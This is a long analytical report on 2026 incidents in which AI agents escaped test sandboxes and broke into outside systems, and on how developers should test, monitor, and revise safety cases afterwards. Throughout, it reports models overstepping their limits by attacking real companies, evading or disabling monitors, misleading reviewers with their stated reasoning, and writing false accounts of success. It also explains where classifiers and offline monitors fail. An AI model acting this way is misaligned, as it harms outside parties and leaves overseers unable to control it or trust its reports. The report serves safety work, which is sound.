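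Anthropic's own researchers are also cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

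Biased reasoning is a more encouraging case. Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored below 2 throughout. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely at the time, so it can't have tuned the training to this test. The fall would be much weaker evidence if developers had trained on the test's scenarios.

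Developers should keep some of the tests they build from incidents out of training. Training directly on a known case can make sense for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's refusals, and Kutasov and colleagues accept it there. But containment failures have broader causes, and the withheld tests are needed to check whether training has addressed those causes or only the known cases.

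The developer should reserve whole types of incident for testing. If a model trains on eighty of a hundred versions of one incident, the remaining twenty will closely resemble its training data. The developer could instead train on tasks in which the target disappears, for example, and test on tasks in which a real company has the same name as the target. Using the reserved tests to choose between versions of a model also makes the tests less reliable, though more slowly than training on them does.

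Published tests can also leak into training data. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it, and future models may be trained on it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. That isn't possible with new models, so some of the reserved tests have to stay unpublished, and developers should filter the published ones out of their training text.

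### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also ran three of its incidents through monitors that had not been active at the time. One was the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which checks each proposed action and can block it. Another was an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions the Claude Code classifier would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
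|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught the incident, because the model wrote about the harm |

Each monitor did badly on a different incident, which is a good argument for using both. The Claude Code classifier probably let the research model through because the attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. The offline monitor missed Mythos 5 because the model's stated reasoning misled it.

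Telling a monitor to be more sceptical may not solve this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes write accounts of their work that convince an AI reviewer they have achieved something when they haven't. Occasionally this happens even when the reviewer has been explicitly told to look for that exact kind of cheating. This is another reason to run a monitor both with and without the model's own account.

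How much protection a monitor gives also depends on what the model does after being blocked. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, and the research model rarely tried to continue. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again, and the classifier blocked that too. Mythos 5 made only fairly simple changes between attempts, so Anthropic thinks the classifier would mostly have kept blocking it. A more inventive model might get past the classifier, and nobody can find that out from old transcripts.

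For security tests, which have to run without the cyber classifiers, Anthropic has since built a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. That is necessary, but it is also the easiest test the monitor could face, because Anthropic built it after seeing the incidents.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. A day is enough time to stop a run, but only if somebody decides to stop it, and nobody did after the alert of 27 June. A monitor is therefore a weak remedy unless it ends the run automatically and the developer tests that function separately. The separate test matters because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September even though its monitoring worked.

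Monitors that depend on written reasoning may also become less effective with each new model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An unchanged monitor that performed well on the old model could miss the same behaviour in the new one.

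If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor reacts, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during reinforcement learning to reduce that risk. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. A developer that finds such an error should retest every monitor that reads the affected model's reasoning.

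### A regression suite for each new model

A regression suite is a set of tests that software engineers rerun after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. A suite for containment needs to test the environment and the monitors as well as the model. IHI distinguishes process measures, which confirm that people carried out a repair, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. A hospital that introduces a new hand gel might check whether staff use it in 95% of encounters with patients, and separately whether infections fall by 20%. In containment, whether every prompt now states the scope is a process measure, and how often the new model leaves that scope is an outcome measure.

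A reasonable suite would have these parts:

| What to test | Cases | How much testing | What blocks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Forbidden connections, the stop command, automatic shutdown, whether tasks are solvable, names that outsiders own | Every environment, before each use | Any failure |
| Model, on known incidents | Missing target, name mix-up, exposed shared service, misuse of permitted internet access | About 360 runs per type of incident | A rise of more than 10 percentage points that the results can't rule out |
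| Model, on reserved incidents | At least two types that the developer has never used in training | The same | The same, or a much worse result than on the known incidents |
| Monitors | Old incident transcripts and new transcripts from the new model, with and without the written reasoning | Every incident | A miss on an incident that the monitor used to catch |

Anthropic has made its simulated security exercise, sandbox tasks and Hugging Face attack a standard part of testing before release. It also plans to add runs that last thousands of turns, tasks that are impossible as specified, and groups of agents.

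The smaller the change a developer needs to detect, the more runs it needs. Anthropic used 150 runs per model for its security exercise, where its two newest models caused severe harm about 30% of the time. With 150 runs each for an old and a new model, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 16 percentage points in the true rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point rise equally reliably would take about 360 runs per model.

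The rule for blocking a new model matters as much as the number of runs. If a model is blocked only when it is clearly worse than the old one, a small or imprecise test will let almost anything through, which is how the version of Mythos 5 without the alignment tasks got past its tests. It is safer to let a new model proceed only if the results rule out a rise of more than an agreed amount, such as 10 points.

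This stricter rule will sometimes fail a new model that is no worse than the old one. Suppose both models have a true rate of 30%. With 150 runs each, the new model would wrongly fail about 40% of the time, because chance differences would make a 10-point rise hard to exclude. With 360 runs each, that falls to about 10%. A developer that wants fewer false alarms can therefore do more runs instead of loosening the rule. These figures assume independent runs, so the developer should spread each model's 360 runs over many different versions of the scenario.

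A limit of zero would be simpler, but it would have stopped all eight models that Anthropic tested on its security exercise. It is realistic for the most serious outcomes, though. None of the eight attacked the simulated Hugging Face, so a single attack by a new model should stop progress until someone has explained it. Even 360 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of just under 1%, by the rule of three.

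The developer should compare the new model with the best earlier one, not just the most recent. Otherwise each generation could be almost 10 points worse than the last and still pass, and after four generations the rate could rise by nearly 40 points. Since the best of several scores is usually partly luck, the developer should run that earlier model again alongside the new one. It should also rerun a model known to fail, such as Mythos 5, because a pass would probably mean the test has broken.

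The suite can't consist only of known incidents. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A suite of sandbox escapes would not cover either of those. Developers also need broader audits, and they should add a case to the suite for each new type of failure an audit finds.

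Testing only the finished model would come too late. The model that got out in January was an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, and Opus 5 showed far more biased reasoning early in its reinforcement learning than at release. A developer should run the suite on any checkpoint before giving it tools or sending it to a partner. OpenAI has said it will test intermediate checkpoints this way, along with models it uses only internally or to train other models. A checkpoint that fails can continue training, but only in an environment that would contain it if it behaved as badly as in the test.

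## Revising the safety case after a repeat

After repairing its sandbox and testing its new model, a developer still has to check its safety claims, because some may no longer be true. This is easier with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and some AI developers now write something similar.

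### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to claim that "this test cannot affect outside systems." No single piece of evidence could support such a broad claim, so the developer divides it into narrower claims that a test or a record can support.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sandbox has no route to the internet | A connection check before each run |
| Nothing in the sandbox gives access to outside accounts | A search for stored passwords and keys |
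| A monitor ends the run within a minute of an escape attempt | Regular drills |
| The organisation finds and repairs faults in these safeguards | Closed repair tasks |

The argument is the reason these claims are enough. Here, an agent needs a network route or a working credential to do harm outside the environment, and if it finds one, the monitor stops it in time. The case should also state the conditions under which it holds, including the model, environment version and run length.

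The other three claims depend on the claim about repairs whenever something breaks, but developers can easily leave it out because it describes the organisation rather than the test.

### Three kinds of doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method around defeaters in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). The developer lists the reasons a claim might be wrong and tries to rule out each one. Defeaters come in three kinds, shown here for the claim that the sandbox has no route to the internet.

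| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An agent loads a public website |
| Undermining | The evidence | Someone ran the connection check on a different machine |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The check tried only direct connections, but a shared service can pass requests on |

In July, OpenAI encountered an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The agents' first attempts to escape through the rebuilt package service failed, but that didn't show that no escape route existed.

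In eliminative argumentation, confidence depends on how many of the listed doubts, called "defeaters", the developer has ruled out. A developer can rule out nine of ten and still have an open internet connection as the tenth, and the count leaves out doubts that nobody has thought of. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) instead calls for confidence to be "indefeasible", which means that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. This standard suits containment better, because one open route can matter more than everything else on the list, but it also depends on somebody having thought of the right doubt.

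Under Assurance 2.0, developers record rejected doubts in the safety case, along with their reasons for rejecting them. After a repeat, investigators can see whether anyone had raised the cause beforehand and why the organisation dismissed it. At OpenAI, such a record would have included the alert of 27 June and the advice that there was no need to stop the run.

### Going through the claims after a failure

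The revision starts with every claim that the incident directly contradicts. If an agent got out through a shared service and nobody noticed for a day, the claims about the network and the monitor were both false.

The developer then looks for other claims that rely on the same evidence, including claims about systems that have not failed. After Anthropic's January incident, for example, testers could not assume that the stop command worked in any test that used the same software. Once Anthropic decided that it shouldn't have inferred a model's beliefs from its written reasoning, it had grounds to review any claim that relied on such reasoning.

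The developer then marks each affected claim as "withdrawn" if it no longer makes the claim, "narrowed" if the claim holds only in more limited conditions, or "still supported" if the remaining evidence is enough. Before running any new tests, the developer should write down what would restore each withdrawn or narrowed claim. Otherwise, it will be tempted to accept whatever the tests show.

For the small safety case, the marks might look like this:

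| Supporting claim | After an agent escapes through a shared service | After a repair and a second escape through the same service |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no route to the internet | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| Nothing in the sandbox gives access to outside accounts | Still supported, if the search would have found any | Narrowed, if it relies on earlier repairs that nobody retested |
| A monitor ends the run within a minute | Narrowed to the routes it watches | Withdrawn, if it missed the second escape too |
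| The organisation finds and repairs faults | Still supported, though with less confidence | Withdrawn |

The claim that the organisation finds and repairs faults can still hold after a first failure, because it describes what the organisation does when something goes wrong. A recurrence contradicts the claim, because the organisation had a chance to remove the cause and didn't. A closed repair task is then no longer good evidence of a fix anywhere in the company, which affects much more of the safety case than the part about one sandbox.

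To restore the repair claim, the developer could have someone outside the responsible team retest a random sample of closed repairs. Twenty passes out of twenty would be encouraging, but the failure rate among the rest could still be almost 14%.

Some later escapes count more heavily against the repair claim than others. If a much stronger model finds a flaw that a thorough search had missed, the organisation may have done its work well and still need to withdraw the network claim. OpenAI's July repeat counts heavily because the company had left the same exposed service in place. Its September failure involved a different gap, in the network filtering, so it is weaker evidence about the July repair. But the automatic shutdown also failed that day, which contradicts any claim that OpenAI could promptly stop a run after detecting an escape.

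### When two safeguards share a weakness

Safety cases often rely on layers of protection, such as a monitor meant to catch whatever gets out of the sandbox. A second layer adds less protection if both layers can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure.

Take a hypothetical sandbox and monitor that each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000:

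0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The shared cause occurs 1 time in 1,000, and each safeguard also fails by itself 9 times in 1,000. The chance that both fail is then:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

That is about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times worse than the independent figure. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would improve it only to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared portion of the failures would improve it to about 1 in 1,700, so making two safeguards' failures less correlated is usually better than adding another similar safeguard.

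Shared weaknesses appeared at both OpenAI and Anthropic last summer. At OpenAI, the 19 July break-in also exposed credentials for the monitoring tool, endangering the barrier and the monitor at once. At Anthropic, the written reasoning that justified Mythos 5's attack also misled the offline monitor.

Repeated failures can help a developer estimate how much its safeguards share the same weaknesses. In the hypothetical example, an independent monitor would fail in 1% of the cases where the sandbox fails, while a monitor with the shared weakness would fail in about 11%. One failure of both safeguards is therefore about eleven times as likely if the weakness is shared, and two separate double failures are more than a hundred times as likely. The developer must also count the escapes that the monitor caught, because if it hears only about the ones that got past both safeguards, every case in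 its records will be a double failure.

### What ten clean test campaigns prove

After a repair, a developer usually runs several test campaigns and treats clean results as evidence that the repair worked. The developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much those results should change its confidence in the repair.

In another hypothetical example, a developer thinks a fix is 70% likely to have worked. If it did, each campaign has a 1% chance of a containment failure, and if it didn't, each has a 20% chance. The chance of ten clean campaigns is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, with a working fix, and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, with a broken one. The updated probability that the fix worked is:

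(0.7 × 0.904) ÷ (0.7 × 0.904 + 0.3 × 0.107) ≈ 95%

One failure in the eleventh campaign would reduce this to about 50%, well below where the developer started. Even at 95%, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten campaigns is still 13%, partly because a fix that works can still fail occasionally.

The starting figure of 70% matters a lot, and a repeat should lower it because a company whose last repair didn't hold has less reason to trust the next one. If the figure starts at 40%, ten clean campaigns raise it to only 85%, and it takes 16 to reach 95%.

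The ten campaigns also tested the fix against a particular model, and a new one may get around it. Suppose there is an even chance that the old results are irrelevant to the new model, which would return the developer's confidence to 70%. Averaging the two cases lowers its overall confidence from 95% to about 83%. Even that may be too high, because the original 70% was also a judgement about the old model.

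METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to later models within a specified scope. Covering future models this way saves work, but the scope has to exclude any model that could invalidate the evidence. The same problem arises within a single model's development. When Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, most or all of the evidence comes from earlier checkpoints. For its newest internal model, Anthropic responded by starting with limited use in places with better controls.

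### Keeping the case current

Most industries write their safety cases before a system enters service and seldom revise them. Cârlan and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) that this is too slow for AI, because the models, their uses and the understanding of risk keep changing. They propose linking each claim to the evidence and system components it depends on. When a test result or component changes, software identifies the affected claims and people decide how to revise them. They demonstrate this on a template for a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

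Part of the method comes from self-driving cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, recommends safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as written, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance measure, such as the number of alerts per week, isn't tied to a particular claim, so it doesn't show which one to reconsider.

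For the small safety case, one indicator could be the time between an escape alert and the end of the run, with a threshold of one minute. With that threshold, OpenAI's slow shutdown on 20 September would have counted as a failed claim whatever the model did in the meantime. Another indicator could be the share of repairs marked as closed that fail a later retest, which would make the claim about the organisation measurable.

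Indicators work only if someone is measuring them. An indicator based on alerts would not have flagged any of Anthropic's four incidents because nobody was monitoring the runs, but a connection check before each run would probably have caught the problem. Cârlan and colleagues also do not address whether the original argument was correct, so their system can keep a flawed safety case up to date.

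### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and that the work had become box-ticking. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

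There had also been a warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fatal fire probably began when fuel reached a hot duct. The two events weren't identical, but the earlier one was a reason to revisit what the safety case said about hot pipes near fuel. AI developers risk the same mistake if they take thousands of uneventful runs as proof that a test environment is safe.

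Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the safety case format itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

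Supporters of safety cases reply that defeaters build that opposing search into the case, and that independent reviewers can add to it. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the cases but shortening them and renaming them "risk cases", to change what their writers look for. These replies are only partly convincing. A team that writes its own defeaters can choose ones it already knows how to answer, and a new name doesn't change who benefits from approval. Giving the search to people who gain nothing if the test goes ahead would help. They could also check whether the case would have accounted for an incident its writers didn't know about, such as Anthropic's January failure.

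### Anthropic's August report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most complete public attempts at a safety case. Its misalignment section makes eight main claims that together support a conclusion about the risk of catastrophe from Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model.

Anthropic's rating of that risk has risen. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) still rated it very low. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Nobody at Anthropic knew yet about the January incident. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August.

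The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the publication date as 14 August and the end of the period covered as 15 July. That period ended eight days before Anthropic started the search that uncovered its first three incidents. Anthropic still cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the higher rating of "low". But it said its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain.

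Raising the risk rating while leaving most of the argument unchanged is cautious, but it isn't a proper revision of a safety case, because readers can't tell which claims the incidents weakened or what would restore them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The overall risk could hardly be very low if one component is low, so the incidents may explain less of the new rating than they seem to.

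Anthropic adjusted some individual claims. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it became less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to spot, and it acknowledged that it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test. Checking four of the main claims against everything known by the end of September gives a clearer result. The marks in the last column are suggestions and were not assigned by Anthropic.

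| Claim in the August report | Evidence from the incidents | Suggested mark |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, but in AISI's test a Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless | Still supported, with less confidence |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Kinds of misalignment that Anthropic had seen before led to break-ins at real organisations | Narrowed to catastrophic harm |
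| Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Seven runs of 10 to 34 hours went wrong without anyone noticing | Narrowed to closely monitored use |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | None of the eight dangers on Anthropic's list is a model attacking outsiders to finish its task | Withdrawn until Anthropic adds that danger or shows why it can't become catastrophic |

Anthropic could fairly object that the report covers catastrophes and that none of the incidents was one, which is why most of these claims still hold in some form. But Anthropic wrote in September that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known kinds of misalignment can be, and that bears directly on the claim about expected harm.

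The claim about mitigation depends on four steps: a model that causes harm will probably make several attempts, many of them will happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic will detect at least one, and it will then stop the problem. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust the detection step when three incidents went unnoticed until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The incidents don't refute the report's claim, because it is mainly about internal use, which Anthropic monitors more closely than it did its partner's tests. But they show that Anthropic can be wrong about which activity it is monitoring.

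The monitoring figures Mowshowitz quotes from the report show how much this matters. One monitor reads a 25% sample of potentially risky actions in the most common coding tools, while some other internal traffic is sampled at 0.2%. If a model made ten separate harmful attempts and the samples were independent, the chance of sampling at least one would be 94% at the 25% rate and 2% at the 0.2% rate. The monitor must also recognise a harmful attempt when it reads one. A second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the categories Anthropic tested it also discards most of the real cases. People then review about 50 transcripts a week.

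Mowshowitz's objection to the threat modelling is close to Leveson's. He argues that dealing with eight dangers Anthropic thought of in advance is little evidence about a ninth, because the eight aren't a fair sample of what might go wrong. He accepts that catastrophe is unlikely in the near term but is inclined to rate the risk as medium. Nobody has precisely defined the boundaries between "very low", "low" and "medium", so it is more useful to argue about the claims than the label.

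Anthropic handled a failure in a different part of the report better. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. After discovering the gap, Anthropic revised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. This is how a developer should treat an undermining defeater. The evidence for the old conclusion depended on a safeguard being on, so that conclusion had to change as well as the new one.

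A developer also has to withdraw a claim everywhere it appears. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

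### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can look for defeaters that a developer has missed, but their access limits what they can find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

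Reviewers who see only the argument can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but they can't easily tell when the evidence itself is wrong, as it was with Anthropic's supposedly offline tests. The agreement on "low" therefore supports the reasoning but is only weak evidence for the facts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It didn't do so, and it redacted nothing, but if developers can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will tend to look better than the full set.

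METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. The reviewed section concerns AI speeding up research, including research on AI itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. That threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation.

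A reviewer can also agree with a risk rating without accepting the argument for it. Anthropic had rated the same research risk as very low in February, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the argument did not adequately support the rating. After a repeat failure, an organisation should ask reviewers to judge both the rating and the argument, because a correct rating that is poorly argued may not stay correct for the next model.

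Even good access doesn't help outside assessors with facts the developer doesn't know. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment period began on 16 February, after Anthropic's January incident but about six months before Anthropic found it.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a safety case is probably its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The overview lists safeguards that could all support a safety case, but it doesn't make the argument. For each safeguard, OpenAI would need to say which earlier claim had failed, how the safeguard restores it, and what result would show that the claim had failed again. OpenAI would then have withdrawn specific claims after the September escape, starting with those about network filtering and automatic shutdown.

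Google's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to reviewing safety cases when a model reaches certain dangerous levels of capability. The commitment covers external releases and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, large-scale internal use. A partner's security test of an unreleased model could fall outside both, even though Gemini broke into three companies during such a test. Google doesn't appear to have published a revised safety case in response. Requiring a review whenever a model escapes containment, whatever its measured capabilities, would close this gap.

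## Deciding when to stop, who investigates and when to restart

Withdrawing a safety claim only helps if someone then stops the work that depended on it. OpenAI's staff had evidence against the package service at least three times before the Hugging Face intrusion: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The security tests were running again by 7 July.

### Why nobody joined the signals

Each signal looked like a different kind of problem. The May team saw odd behaviour by research agents, the June alert was about a scan of the internal network, and the July outage was an issue for whoever kept the service running. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams.

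The June responders came close, because they had connected the scan to the message board. They didn't know the history, but asking the research teams whether anyone had seen this before might have revealed the May sighting. The July responders had an even better chance, because the June alert was only eight days old and they had found evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the same service.

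OpenAI doesn't explain why the leaders responsible for incident response knew nothing about the board. Perhaps the staff who had seen it had no clear channel for reporting it, or thought it too minor to report. A shared register of incidents would solve the first problem. The second calls for a reporting rule that doesn't depend on how alarming an event seems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports the company's admission that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But OpenAI is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately, so the organisational cause of the July failure is still not public.

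In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of damage to the seals in shuttle booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, through which an organisation can come to see serious warnings as minor. She stressed that the people involved believed they were following the rules.

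In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and NASA treated it largely as a maintenance problem. The investigation board compared the accident with the loss of Challenger and concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of that first disaster. A search for related technical flaws would not have linked the two, because foam has little in common with the rubber seals that failed on Challenger.

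AISI's decision on open internet access fits Vaughan's pattern well, since open access had worked with earlier models and nobody revisited the decision in time. OpenAI's case is less clear. Researchers there told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests that some staff may have got used to them. But METR's visits began in late July, and the researchers may have learned of this tendency only after the intrusion. If different people saw each signal, nobody had a chance to get used to them, and the failure was in communication.

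### What a rule based on repeats would have required

A rule can make up for some of this by fixing the response in advance. A simple version has three steps:

1. After any containment failure or attempt, staff enter it in a company-wide register within a day and search for earlier cases involving the same service, task or safeguard.
2. If they find one, they stop every run that shares the suspected cause until someone removes or isolates it.
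3. If the failure follows a repair, they stop that whole class of work, and someone outside the responsible team decides when it restarts.

The table applies the rule to what OpenAI's staff knew at each date.

| Date | What staff knew | What the rule would have required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Nothing, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing, because nobody had noticed | Training continued |
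| Around 26 May | Agents were using a message board, and some had forbidden internet access | Search the logs and, on finding the earlier notes and escape attempt, cut agents off from the service | No recorded response |
| 27 June | A security test was using the service as a message board and a way into the network | Stop the test and isolate the service | The run continued |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control | Keep the tests off until OpenAI had isolated or replaced the service | Rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
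| 19–20 July | Agents had broken into connected systems, after the repair | Stop all such tests, with an outside decision on restarting | Blocked the test and removed the service |
| 20 September | A model had reached the internet, after further repairs | Stop that class of training, with an outside decision on restarting | Paused training |

The rule would have stopped the June run two weeks before agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A thorough log search in May would have moved the stop another month earlier. OpenAI's actions in late July and September were close to what the rule would have required, so the rule would mainly have made OpenAI act sooner.

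These dates are easy to pick out afterwards, and the rule would also have stopped runs that turned out to be harmless. The rule does nothing about failures that nobody detects, including all four of Anthropic's. It also depends on staff describing problems broadly enough in the register. If they had recorded each flaw in the package service as a separate problem, the second step would never have applied.

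### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI's plan, published in August, instead bases escalation on severity. The company is developing triggers that cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls. These triggers would have covered even the failed attempt of 8 May.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of written reasoning raises an alert. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

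That reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas now a run should stop unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. But OpenAI needs to define "false alarm" carefully. The June responders correctly traced the activity to a security test, and someone under time pressure could easily close such an alert because the activity had been explained. An alert should count as false only if the activity didn't happen or someone had authorised it beforehand.

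Thirty minutes is also a long time for these agents. On 26 June they created two administrator accounts 22 minutes after obtaining an administrator credential. On 11 July Hugging Face's systems first disclosed their own credentials, and within 26 minutes agents had posted them on the message board. If notification and assessment each took the full half hour, a pause would come an hour after the alert. That would still have limited the Hugging Face intrusion, which continued for two more days. But breaches of the most important boundaries should trigger an automatic stop. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

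The plan will also define who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration. This matters because the tests resumed on 7 July even though the response leaders didn't know what earlier teams had found. But none of the triggers OpenAI has described depends on whether a similar event has happened before. OpenAI could raise an event's severity by one level whenever the register contains an earlier match.

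On 20 September the alert came well within the target, and the decision to stop evidently came much faster than in July, but the automatic shutdown failed. In October, Rao (2026) reported a more basic problem in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*: agents can interfere with the monitoring itself.

Outsiders have also tested the monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's publications, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system and found a number of new vulnerabilities. An earlier three-week METR exercise at Anthropic found several there. These tests are useful, but a deadline that starts when an alert arrives gives no protection if an agent can prevent the alert.

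### Anthropic's halt and staged restart

Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It began reviewing old transcripts the same day and had not yet found any incidents. This is the summer's strongest example of a company acting on another company's failure, though stopping early took little sacrifice because the review's first results came a day later.

The restart took longer and happened in stages. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed internal security tests with a new live monitor and external tests under new requirements for partners. It had also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an updated monitor.

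Anthropic was still considering several explanations for its models' behavior when it resumed most of the work, and its full alignment assessment appeared in September. Restarting before the cause is known is defensible if the new barriers hold whatever the model's motives, since a sealed sandbox works whether or not biased reasoning caused the behavior. It's harder to defend for training, because the model may be learning the habit under investigation.

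The partner requirements also address the risk of relying on one layer of protection. Besides checking the sandbox and the task, partners have to run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise when a model leaves its scope. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. The best evidence that these measures work would be how often the monitor ends a run, how often it does so wrongly, and how many partners fail the checks before a test begins.

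### Who should investigate

A developer's own investigators know the systems and can start immediately, but they also decide what the public learns. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account of the same intrusion includes code and evidence from its own systems that OpenAI's report lacks. Investigators need the prompt to judge whether a later incident is a repeat, because they have to compare what each model was told it could do.

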